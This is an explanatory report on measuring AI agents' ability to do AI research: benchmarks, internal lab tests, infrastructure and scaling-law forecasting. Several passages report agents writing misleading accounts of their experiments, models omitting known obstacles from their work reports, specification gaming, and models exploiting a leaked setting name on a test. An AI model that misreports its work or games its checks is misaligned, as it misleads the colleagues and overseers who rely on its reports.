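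### What one target paper can show

A success on InnovationEval would have been strong evidence, because it would have shown that an agent can find a method as good as SDPO without help. The failures are weaker evidence, because an agent able to solve one in five problems of this kind would still have an 80% chance of failing on any given one. SDPO may also be unusually hard to find, or may depend on an insight that these two models lacked.

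The comparison is also hard on the agents because it leaves out the researchers who worked on similar problems and found nothing. SDPO became the target because it had worked well enough to become a paper. *RE-Bench*, an older set of seven research-engineering problems, gives some idea of how often skilled people fall short of a good known solution. In 71 eight-hour attempts, human experts matched or beat the strong reference solutions 24% of the time and scored zero 18% of the time. InnovationEval gave its agents far more compute than an eight-hour exercise would use, so the 24% does not carry over, but it does suggest that an agent can miss the target and still be as good as many human researchers.

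The agents' conduct is more informative than the score because it depends less on the choice of paper. Two models from different companies both resorted to reruns and wrote misleading accounts. This evidence comes from only one task, but the weakness would matter in almost any research where the answer is unknown.

A target paper also stays useful as a test for only a short time. New models had apparently learned this one within months. Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat the test, which will need a supply of papers too recent for the models to have seen. Using several papers at once would also help. *MLRC-Bench* did that with seven open problems from machine-learning research competitions, and its best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entrant. That agent's model dates from December 2024, however, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

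### Work without an agreed score

InnovationEval hid the method but still told the agents what to improve and gave them a baseline to beat. Much of the work in a lab starts without either. For example, a team that wants to know whether a model has become more honest first has to invent a measurement, and it can't use a published number to confirm that the measurement captures honesty.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, 2026, included work of this kind. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026 (METR, 2026), also used a set of rated conceptual arguments. Such arguments are some way from machine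 learning, but they test whether a model can recognise good reasoning when no experiment will settle the matter.

The results on evaluation design are mixed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR described newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Saying only that none of the designs were useful therefore probably makes the models sound further behind than METR thinks they are.

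Judgment may improve more slowly than coding because it is harder to grade. Reinforcement learning requires a way to grade each attempt, and software can check programs and mathematical answers automatically and in large numbers. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was good, and experts may disagree even then. Models can still be trained on this kind of work, but each grade takes more time and effort to obtain and is less reliable.

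### More experiments, and better agents

Agents may not need good judgment if they can simply try everything. They work around the clock, a lab can run many copies at once, and each copy costs far less than a researcher. Some evidence supports this. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers a contest to train a small image classifier to a set accuracy as fast as possible. Two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, mostly trimmed the length of an existing training schedule. Fable introduced new ideas and got the best result. (The title also credits it with leading at specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task while evading its purpose.)

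That contest suits agents unusually well. One training run takes seconds, and each score in the post is an average over 200 runs, so its random error is only about 7% of the variation between single runs. Researchers cannot repeat every idea 200 times when each post-training experiment takes hours on several chips.

Testing more ideas also helps only so much if the added ideas are weaker. Suppose agents add 900 ideas to the lab's original 100, but only 1% of the new ones help. The lab now has 19 good ideas among 1,000. About 15 of them pass the first test, along with 49 useless ones, and the second test leaves 12 real improvements and between two and three false ones. Compared with testing and retesting the original 100, the lab gets nearly twice as many real improvements for more than nine times as many experiments. That may well be worth it when experiments are cheap. When chips are the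 main cost, the lab would gain more from agents that propose better ideas.

A model could rank the ideas before anyone runs them, but its rankings may be unreliable. In *MLRC-Bench*, language models' ratings of how innovative a method was did not match how well it performed, though those models were much older than current ones.

Agents also have to learn from the experiments they run. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played an obscure card-based game up to 30 times, took notes, and knew that only the last fifth of the games would count. Their scores did not improve with practice. They also tried few of the possible starting decks, although the deck was the most important choice in each game and most of the games were for learning. A board game is a loose analogy for research, and the models tested (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5)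 all predate Fable 5. But in InnovationEval, Sol and Fable 5 similarly spent GPU time on near-copies of runs they had already done.

Agents are already useful for running experiments that someone else has designed. The Decoder reports that Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Sol's instructions were to find the right configurations, choose the GPUs, start the training script and check that everything worked. This is real lab work, but the training method already existed.

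The reason to expect more from agents soon is how fast they are improving. Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have. On METR's original tasks, the length of the tasks the best models could complete doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America, and the updated plot shows continued exponential progress on checkable tasks. No comparable curve exists for work that is hard to check. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends there to remain difficult to establish, so outsiders may not be able to tell how fast agents are improving at research questions nobody has answered.

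## What does a lab's private code and infrastructure add to the task?

A lab's private software makes some tasks easier than reproducing a paper, because so much of it already works. For example, OpenAI's Sol could post-train the smaller model Luna without writing a training program, whereas an agent on PaperBench starts with an empty folder. Private software also makes some tasks harder, because other people depend on it and no public source explains it.

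### What surrounds an experiment

| Part | What it does | Counterpart when an agent reproduces a paper from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Shared codebase | Holds the training code that many teams use and edit | A new folder with one script that runs everything |
| Data pipeline | Collects text, filters it, removes duplicates and cuts it into tokens | Usually a public dataset, ready to download |
| Job scheduler | Assigns chips to runs and decides which run goes first | One chip, reserved for the agent |
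| Custom kernels | Speed up common operations on particular chips | The kernels in standard libraries |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Give the model practice tasks and grade its attempts | Whatever environment the paper used, often a public one |
| Private evaluations | Test models on questions that outsiders have not seen | The measurements named in the paper |
| Stored results | Let researchers compare a new run with old ones | The numbers printed in the paper |

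Frontier labs publish little of this software, but open projects show how its parts fit together. In November 2025, the nonprofit institute Ai2 released its OLMo 3 models along with their training text, the tools that cleaned it, the training code and checkpoints from many stages of training. Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, also does its research in public. Its researchers describe an experiment on a public page before they run it, then write it as a chain of steps, such as filtering text, splitting it into tokens, training and evaluation.

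Marin's software stores the output of each step under a label computed from the settings that produced it. If a researcher changes only the learning rate, the software reuses the tokenized data and repeats only the training and evaluation. If preparing the data takes 10 hours and the later steps take 22, testing ten learning rates takes 10 + 10 × 22 = 230 hours, instead of 320 without reuse. Reuse saves no time when the researcher changes the text filter, because every later step depends on it.

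Custom kernels also save time. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, directly on a chip. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, published several of its own in February 2025, along with a library for moving data between chips. If one operation takes up half of a 60-day run and a new kernel makes it 1.2 times as fast, the run finishes five days sooner. But a subtle error in the kernel could spoil the whole run, so engineers have to check that it is correct as well as fast.

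Private evaluations need checking too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes a biology test in which the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target. The model was not supposed to know how many did, but the name of one setting in the test environment included "single_true", and some unfinished versions of the model worked out from it that there was only one. OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after publishing them, because it had configured the test wrongly. Such mistakes can mislead a researcher who relies on a lab's internal scores to choose between two models, and no outside paper will reveal them.

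The infrastructure also includes rules about who may run what. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts access to them. It also monitors every use of the model with tools, and on-call staff can stop a job. When it introduced these rules, it paused jobs that did not yet comply. An experiment inside a lab can therefore stop for reasons unrelated to its code or idea.

### Changing code that other people use

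An agent reproducing a paper can organise its code in any way, since nobody will build on it after grading. An engineer in a lab usually changes one part of a system that colleagues are also using.

An engineer might change how the training code packs short documents into long sequences. If the change crashed another team's run, the problem would be easy to notice. But it might instead raise the score of every new model by 0.3 points without breaking anything. If a colleague then tests a useless idea and gets 60.3, against a stored baseline of 60.0, the idea looks like a small success. Rerunning the baseline with the new code would expose the mistake, but the colleague has little reason to do that without knowing that the packing has changed.

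Some dependencies of this kind are undocumented. For example, an evaluation script may work only because the packing code happens to put a certain marker between documents. Employees often learn about these dependencies by asking the person who wrote the code.

Honest reporting matters more in a shared system, because colleagues build on work they have not checked. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that its two November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The grader in a reproduction test finds the problem by running the code, but in a lab it may surface weeks later in someone else's experiment.

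An agent may also know less about a lab's code than about public code. The public text that language models train on includes many programs that use popular open-source libraries, but it doesn't include a lab's private libraries, so the agent has to work out how those behave from the files it can access.

Existing code can still help a lot. In both AutoExperiment and RECLAIM, agents did worst when the most code was missing. PaperBench, which forbids agents from using the authors' code, may therefore understate how well the same agent would do with a lab's working tools, at least when the task is to make small changes to those tools.

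OpenAI's KernelGen 1P tests how well an agent handles unfamiliar code. The agent must write a kernel for hardware that OpenAI developed itself, which public code is unlikely to cover in any detail. The kernel has to give correct answers and run faster than a baseline, and the agent may not cheat by moving the work to another processor or manipulating the timer. OpenAI reports that Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both perform strongly.

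So a lack of public examples does not by itself keep a strong model from doing useful work on private systems. But OpenAI also gave the agent reference materials, a ready development environment, and tests for correctness and speed. An employee changing an old and poorly documented part of the codebase may have none of these. A lab can narrow the gap by writing better documentation for its agents or training a model on its own code, but outsiders could not measure how much that helped.

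### What model reports leave out

Outsiders cannot practise on a frontier lab's training recipe because the lab does not publish it. The Astra card describes the model's data and training in two short paragraphs, which say that OpenAI used diverse datasets, filtered them partly to reduce personal information, and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before answering. Elsewhere, the card attributes Astra's better alignment partly to changes in the composition of its pretraining data but does not describe those changes.

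A system card is a safety document, so readers shouldn't expect a full recipe from it, but a good open-weight report discloses far more. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the technical report for its Kimi K2 model in July 2025, along with the model's weights.

| | GPT-6 Astra system card | Kimi K2 report |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Not given | 1 trillion, of which 32 billion are active for each token |
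| Amount of pretraining text | Not given | 15.5 trillion tokens |
| Data mixture | Not given | Four broad kinds of text, without their proportions |
| Learning rate | Not given | 0.0002 for the first 10 trillion tokens, then a gradual fall to 0.00002 |
| Text per training step | Not given | 67 million tokens |
| Failed attempts | Not given | An optimiser that made a smaller test model unstable |

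(An optimiser is the rule that decides how each training step changes the parameters.)

Anyone can estimate the size of the training run from the right-hand column. Pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion), by the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, over some 230,000 steps. The Astra card gives too little information for even this estimate.

An outsider could not rebuild Kimi K2 from its report either, because Moonshot did not release the training text or the exact proportions in which it was mixed. OLMo 3 is much closer to being reproducible, because Ai2 released the text as well. The most complete recipes are for models some way behind the frontier, so a test that draws its tasks from public work will lean towards those models.

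Of the things papers leave out, failed attempts are the hardest to make up for. A few reports mention some. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model has a short section on two methods that did not work, and Marin keeps its unsuccessful experiments public. A lab that records its own failures has many more to consult.

In the earlier example, 10 of 100 ideas help. Suppose such records let the lab rule out 40 of the 90 useless ideas in advance. The lab would then run 60 experiments instead of 100. Its test would pass 8 good ideas and 2.5 useless ones, so about 24% of the apparent wins would be false, down from 36%. Someone outside the lab with the same ideas and the same test would have to run all 100 experiments.

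These records can also mislead. If a bug ruined the first attempt at a good idea, the archive lists the idea as a failure, and later researchers may never try it again. An agent with access to the archive would need to judge how well someone had run each old experiment.

### OpenAI's pull-request test

Labs can avoid some of the limits of public tests by building tests from their own work. OpenAI did this with pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues review before accepting. Each test starts from a company repository as it was before an employee made a change. The agent gets a written description of the change and edits the files, and hidden tests then check whether the new code works.

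OpenAI's o1 model, from late 2024, completed about 12% of the tasks, and GPT-5 completed about 45% in August 2025. A later test, Monorepo-Bench, seems from its name to cover similar work in the company's main shared repository. OpenAI dropped it from its safety testing with the launch of GPT-5.6 in 2026 because scores were getting too close to the maximum to distinguish between models.

A high score on a test like this is good evidence that private code isn't a major obstacle when someone has already decided what to change. The description supplies the results of much of the work that precedes a pull request, such as noticing that the code needs changing and choosing among several ways to change it. Hidden tests also can't check everything a colleague would look for in a review, such as whether the new code will be easy to maintain.

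### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

OpenAI-Proof Q&A was meant to be much harder. It consisted of 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. A typical problem was a model that had unexpectedly got worse, or a strange pattern in the measurements from a training run. The agent was given the relevant code and the run's output files, and had to explain the cause.

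GPT-5 solved about 2% of the test's problems in August 2025, and newer models were still below 10% at the end of that year. When OpenAI reviewed the test in 2026, it found that some of the problems were impossible to solve under test conditions, and it withdrew the test for that reason. The low scores are therefore not strong evidence that models could not handle the most difficult parts of a lab's work.

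OpenAI does not say how many of the problems were impossible. If five were, a perfect agent could have scored only 75%, and GPT-5's 2% would still be only 2.7% of the achievable score. If 18 were, the same 2% would be 20% of the achievable score. The flaw probably doesn't account for all of the early failures, unless it affected nearly the whole test, but nobody should now treat those scores as reliable.

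A problem that lab employees solved may become impossible when someone turns it into a test. The employees could start new runs, look at other systems and ask whoever had last changed the code. If the crucial clue came from one of those sources, an agent with only a folder of files would never find it. A test made from lab work can easily leave out something essential because the work depends so much on the systems and people around it.

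### Debugging OpenAI's experiments

The replacement is the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, which contains 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. Each took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Fixing such bugs often requires searching through a lot of information but no new infrastructure, so OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of wider research ability.

GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% in September 2026, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 88%. OpenAI reports a meaningful improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, but the score was below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability for AI self-improvement.

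GPT-5 scored 2% on the old test and Astra scored 78% on the new one, but the difference doesn't measure a year's progress, because the problems are different and some of the old ones had no reachable answer. The new result is still impressive because the new test, unlike a reproduction test, uses a lab's own code and mistakes that took up significant amounts of skilled people's time.

The debugging tasks still resemble reproducing a paper in that someone already knows the answer, because every task contains a fault that a person found and fixed. In ordinary research, as with Fable 5.1's attempts at SDPO, the agent also has to decide whether a disappointing result comes from a bug at all. Six of OpenAI's tasks are closer to this, because the model has to rediscover bad behaviour or faulty training environments that researchers found in real experiments, without being told what to look for.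 OpenAI does not give a separate score for these six, though it would be more informative about research judgment than the total.

The Astra card also reports a reproduction score for the same model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, asked agents to rebuild six biological AI models from published papers. A version of Astra without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. Astra therefore improved on Sol both at reproducing papers and at debugging OpenAI's experiments, as one would expect if the two abilities are related, but comparing only two models cannot show how closely. The 83% and the 78% are not comparable, because the first measures how well the rebuilt models worked and the second is the share of problems solved.

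Most of OpenAI's other self-improvement tests rely less on its private systems. In one, the agent must speed up the training of a small language model on a single H100. The score is the share of the original training time saved, so the best human score of 72.38% means training about 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI cautions that success at this scale does not show that an agent can design and run frontier pretraining. In another test, the agent has five hours to post-train a small open model. OpenAI found that the GPT-5.6 models often relied on a narrow set of strategies and sometimes tuned a model so closely to the test that its performance suffered.

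In September, OpenAI's overall judgment was that GPT-6 Astra fell below the High level, that of a good mid-career research engineer. Within eleven weeks, on November 17, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes the card's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra meets that level and is the first model OpenAI has released outside the company to do so. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it.

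### Anthropic's research suites

Anthropic has two internal suites of AI research tasks and lists six tasks in the first: writing kernels, forecasting time series, text-based reinforcement learning, language-model training, reinforcement learning for a four-legged robot, and building a new compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run.

Scores on the language-model task rose quickly. The agent has to speed up the training code for a small model that runs on ordinary processors. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average in May 2025. Opus 4.5 made it about 16 times as fast that November, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

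By the time of Opus 4.6, in February 2026, models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer rule anything out. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reports that Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher. METR considered the survey weak evidence, but agreed that catastrophic risk from the model automating research was very low, partly because of its own tests and because the public had been using the model for months.

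If both companies' judgments are right, a model can reach the top of a lab's own research tests before it can do a junior researcher's job. One likely reason is that tasks such as speeding up a training program have a clear goal, a quick automatic score and few connections to anyone else's work. Although these tasks come from inside a lab, in those respects they are more like reproducing a paper than changing a system that hundreds of colleagues use.

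## How do labs predict a large run from small experiments?

An idea for pretraining a frontier model, unlike a faster version of a small training program, can be fully tested only in a very large run, and a lab can't afford many of those.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of released models. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23% and 12% of this spending. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. OpenAI's other $4.5 billion would have been enough to repeat its final runs only about nine times, and detecting a small gain can take 50 runs of each version, as in the earlier example.

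Full-size tests would also take too long. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the main reason for learning to forecast is that extensive tuning isn't feasible on a run that large.

Small models take far less compute to train. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model, compute grows with the square of the model's size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run of a model with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million parameters, or 1,024 runs with 34 million.

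### Training a ladder of models

Labs therefore rely on proxy experiments, small and cheap runs that help them predict what a change would do in a much larger one. A single small run can't show how a gain varies with size, so researchers train a ladder, which is a series of models with increasing amounts of compute. A test might go like this:

1. Researchers train the baseline with, for example, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations.
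2. They fit a curve to the final losses and extend it to the planned run of 10²⁵ operations.
3. They train the same ladder with the proposed change and compare the two curves.
4. If the change looks good, they confirm it at an intermediate size, such as 10²³ operations.
5. They commit to the large run, usually with many changes at once.

The four small runs in this example take 1.11 × 10²² operations in total, about 1/900 of the large run. The confirmation run takes nine times as much compute as those four combined, so it makes sense to save it for the best candidates.

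Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current version of the procedure. Beam is an open-weight model whose pretraining took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, estimated from its 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection AI tests every change on a ladder of model sizes, then confirms bundles of changes at the next-largest size, in case some changes work badly together. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) also lists a framework for making pretraining choices based on how they scale as part of Microsoft AI's development process.

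Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes using small runs to choose training text. Meta trained several small models on each candidate mixture and used them to predict how a large model would perform on the same mixture. It then trained a larger model on the chosen candidate and checked its benchmark scores. The final mixture was roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text.

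To estimate the value of a small specialised dataset, Meta took an 8-billion-parameter model that was halfway through training and gave it a short final stage on 40 billion tokens, with the new dataset making up 30% of the mix. This took less compute than training a new series of models of increasing size for every dataset.

### The scaling law

The curve in step 2 is a scaling law. The most widely used formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022, is

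$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the final loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is from limited data. A and B set how large these terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from their small runs. If α were 0.3, doubling the number of parameters would shrink the second term by 19%.

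Compute C is about 6ND, so a lab with a fixed amount has to divide it between a larger model (N) and more text (D). The loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, where a 1% increase in either N or D would reduce the loss by the same amount. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) recounts that Hoffmann's team found α and β to be about equal, so model size and data should grow together. With 100 times the compute, a lab would train a model about 10 times as large on about 10 times as much text.

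If researchers always choose the best split, they can write the loss as a function of compute alone:

$$L(C) = E + aC^{-b}, \qquad b = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Here a is another fitted constant, and b controls how quickly the reducible loss, L − E, falls as compute grows.

To choose Llama 3's size and amount of training text, Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters with compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations. At each budget, the losses formed a U-shaped curve, because a model that is too small can't learn enough and one that is too large is trained on too little text. Meta used the lowest points of these curves to work out how the best amount of text grows with compute. For a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, this gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens.

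Meta's final model had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta expected a small departure from the best split between parameters and tokens to make little difference, because the loss curves had become flatter at larger compute budgets.

### What a gain is worth in compute

A drop of 0.01 in the loss is hard to interpret by itself. Labs can convert it into a compute multiplier, the factor by which the baseline's training compute would have to grow to match the gain. If the new method reaches a loss of L_new with compute C, the multiplier m solves E + a(mC)^(−b) = L_new, which gives

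$$m = \left(\frac{L_{\text{old}}-E}{L_{\text{new}}-E}\right)^{1/b}$$

where L_old is the baseline's loss with the same compute C. Reflection AI uses an equivalent formula.

Suppose b is 0.05 and a change cuts the reducible loss by 3% at every scale. The multiplier is then (1/0.97)²⁰, or about 1.84, so a run of 10²⁵ operations with the change would match a baseline run of 1.84 × 10²⁵. A 3% cut equals that much extra compute because, with b at 0.05, even ten times the compute reduces the reducible loss by only 11%.

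The exponent 0.05 is close to the one for compute in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) gives as about 0.050. But the 2020 formula has no term E for irreducible loss, so its exponent describes how the total loss falls. The loss that remains after subtracting E falls faster. If α and β are both 0.3, b is 0.15, and the same 3% cut is equivalent to a much smaller increase in compute.

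| Cut in reducible loss | Multiplier if b = 0.05 | Multiplier if b = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| 3% | 1.84 | 1.23 |
| 4% | 2.26 | 1.31 |

The table also shows how a small measurement error affects the multiplier. If b is 0.05 and the measured cut of 3% could be off by one percentage point either way, the true multiplier could be from 1.5 to 2.3.

Multipliers are useful for planning because independent gains can be multiplied together. Three changes worth 1.84 each would together be worth about 6.2 times the compute if they didn't interfere with each other and each gain stayed the same at larger sizes, but neither condition always holds.

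### Tuning small models

A ladder gives a fair comparison only if researchers tune both versions well at every size. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters with many random combinations of hyperparameters, then checked how well the best results predicted the performance of larger models. With four combinations per size, they could not see a scaling law. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Other choices that researchers often debate, such as which parameters to count, made much less difference.

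Small models take so many attempts to tune because few combinations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character (another unit for loss) of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. A researcher who tries four random combinations would therefore have a 28% chance of finding one that good for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one.

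The baseline needs as many tuning runs as the new method, just as it needs as many reruns. Thorough tuning is practical at this scale because even at 34 million parameters, 256 runs use only a quarter as much compute as a single run at one billion parameters.

### Why the best learning rate changes with width

Labs can't try 256 combinations at full size, so they must work out the large model's hyperparameters from small models. Copying a small model's hyperparameters unchanged usually fails. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple image classifiers of different widths (the number of units in a layer). Under ordinary settings, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results in the widest.

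A learning rate that changes a narrow network's output by a sensible amount will change a wide network's output far too much, because each unit adds up signals from all n units in the layer before it. When training starts, the weights on those signals are random, so many of the signals cancel out and their sum grows only with the square root of n. Standard software compensates by making the starting weights smaller in wide networks. But training then changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes mostly don't cancel and their combined effect grows with n itself.

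Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network of width n. It multiplies an input x by n weights, U, multiplies each result by a second weight from V, and adds up the products. One training step adds some multiple θ of U to V, which changes the output by θ(U·U)x, plus some other terms. U·U is a sum of n squares that average about 1, so it is about n. This part of the change is therefore about 256θx at width 256 and 8,192θx at width 8,192. Dividing V's learning rate by n keeps this part at about θx at any width.

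Their method, the maximal update parametrization or µP, makes corrections of this kind throughout the network. With Adam, a common optimiser, it divides the learning rate by the network's width in the hidden and output layers but not in the input layer. It also starts the output layer with smaller weights and adjusts the attention calculation. A researcher can then find the best overall learning rate on a narrow model and use it for a wide one. Yang and colleagues tuned a model of 40 million parameters and transferred its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The resulting model beat the published scores for that version, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining.

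Llama 3's settings show a similar pattern, with the peak learning rate roughly halved each time the width doubles. Its three models have widths of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384, and Meta set their peak learning rates at 0.0003, 0.00015 and 0.00008.

µP doesn't solve the whole problem. Its theory covers width, while the evidence for transferring settings to deeper models or longer training was only experimental. Yang and colleagues also warn that some settings do not transfer, including weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero during training.

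Marin, the open project described earlier, uses newer methods for both of these problems. *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one model in Marin's Delphi suite, gives a learning rate that includes a factor of (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For a run of 600 billion tokens, this factor alone lowers the rate to about 19% of its reference value. Marin's optimiser also holds the overall size of each set of weights constant, so the recipe no longer needs weight decay.

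Lourie and colleagues suggest that several transfer methods work reasonably well because large models are less sensitive to their hyperparameters, which often makes a rough estimate good enough.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on some of the company's own code by fitting the compute formula to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using partial results from the run. OpenAI reports that the prediction was highly accurate but gives no figure for the error.

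OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems in the HumanEval test, using models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. Labs can't extrapolate reliably from small models that almost never solve a problem.

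Benchmark scores are harder to forecast than loss because a model can improve without its score changing. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 10% and one of the wrong answers 40%. If training raises the right answer to 30% and lowers the wrong one to 35%, the model still picks the wrong answer and scores zero. Marin found that its own models' benchmark scores stayed near chance below about 10²¹ training operations, even while the underlying probabilities improved smoothly.

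Meta forecast Llama 3's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, in two steps. It first used its ladder of small runs to predict the probability that the model would give to correct answers. It then converted this probability into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to the ladder and to older Llama 2 models. The final run used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest runs on the ladder, and the forecast was only slightly too low. ARC Challenge was probably fairly easy to forecast, because strong models already scored near the top, where the curve is flat and an error in the predicted probability hardly changes the accuracy.

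Errors can also build up from one step to the next. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), from researchers at Apple, found that predicting benchmark scores directly from compute worked better than the two-step method.

Marin has published the most precise prediction of loss. Its researchers used runs with 300 times less compute to forecast the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model trained with 10²³ operations, and the actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. The result is more convincing because they registered the forecast in advance, so nobody could adjust the curve after seeing the answer.

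An error of 0.2% in the predicted loss can still matter. If the loss were 2.5 and 1.0 of that were reducible, the error would be 0.5% of the reducible part. That would correspond to about 3% of the compute if the scaling exponent b were 0.15, or 11% if b were 0.05. A forecast this accurate can help a lab plan a run, but the lab couldn't use it to reliably detect a change equivalent to only a few percent of the compute.

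*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a second forecast for a different kind of model, which uses only 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters for each token. Marin predicted a loss of 2.252, and the finished model reached a lower loss. This was good for the project, but an overly pessimistic forecast could also lead a lab to reject a good idea.

Language models can make some forecasts of this kind. In one example from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), Claude Opus 5 saw the early part of a loss curve, along with the run's settings and code, and predicted the rest. Its average error was 0.045, compared with 0.58 when it saw only the curve and 1.24 for repeating the last known value. The settings and code made the forecast much more accurate here, but this was a single run of a very small model, so it is weak evidence about frontier training.

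### Forecasting reinforcement learning

The formula for pretraining loss doesn't fit reinforcement learning well, because success there is usually a pass rate, which can't go above 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use an S-shaped curve instead. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with the earlier formulas, it is

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{k}}$$

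R₀ is the pass rate before training, and R_max is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is.

An invented example shows why they fit a curve instead of comparing scores after a short run. Suppose two training recipes both start from a pass rate of 30%, with k equal to 1. The fast recipe has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway from 30% to that ceiling in 2,000 GPU-hours. The slow recipe has a ceiling of 60% and takes 8,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. The fast recipe leads 43% to 40% after 4,000 GPU-hours, but the slow one leads 58% to 50% after 100,000.

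Khatri and colleagues first tested design choices for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some made training unstable after that. They ran the stable ones for longer and combined the best into a single recipe. They then removed one component at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. For each run, they fitted the curve to the first half and checked it against the second. Most components affected how quickly the model learned more than how good it could become. One exception was changing the numerical precision of the model's final layer, which raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%.

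In the main test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The results closely followed the prediction. They repeated the test with a larger model, fitting the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extending it to 45,000. The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

| Forecast | Quantity | How far beyond the data | Result |
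|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Loss on company code | 10,000 times the compute | Highly accurate, with no error figure |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Programming problems solved | 1,000 times | Good, but too high for the easiest group |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Accuracy on science questions | 3,800 times | Slightly too low |
| Marin, Delphi | Loss | 300 times | Within 0.2% |
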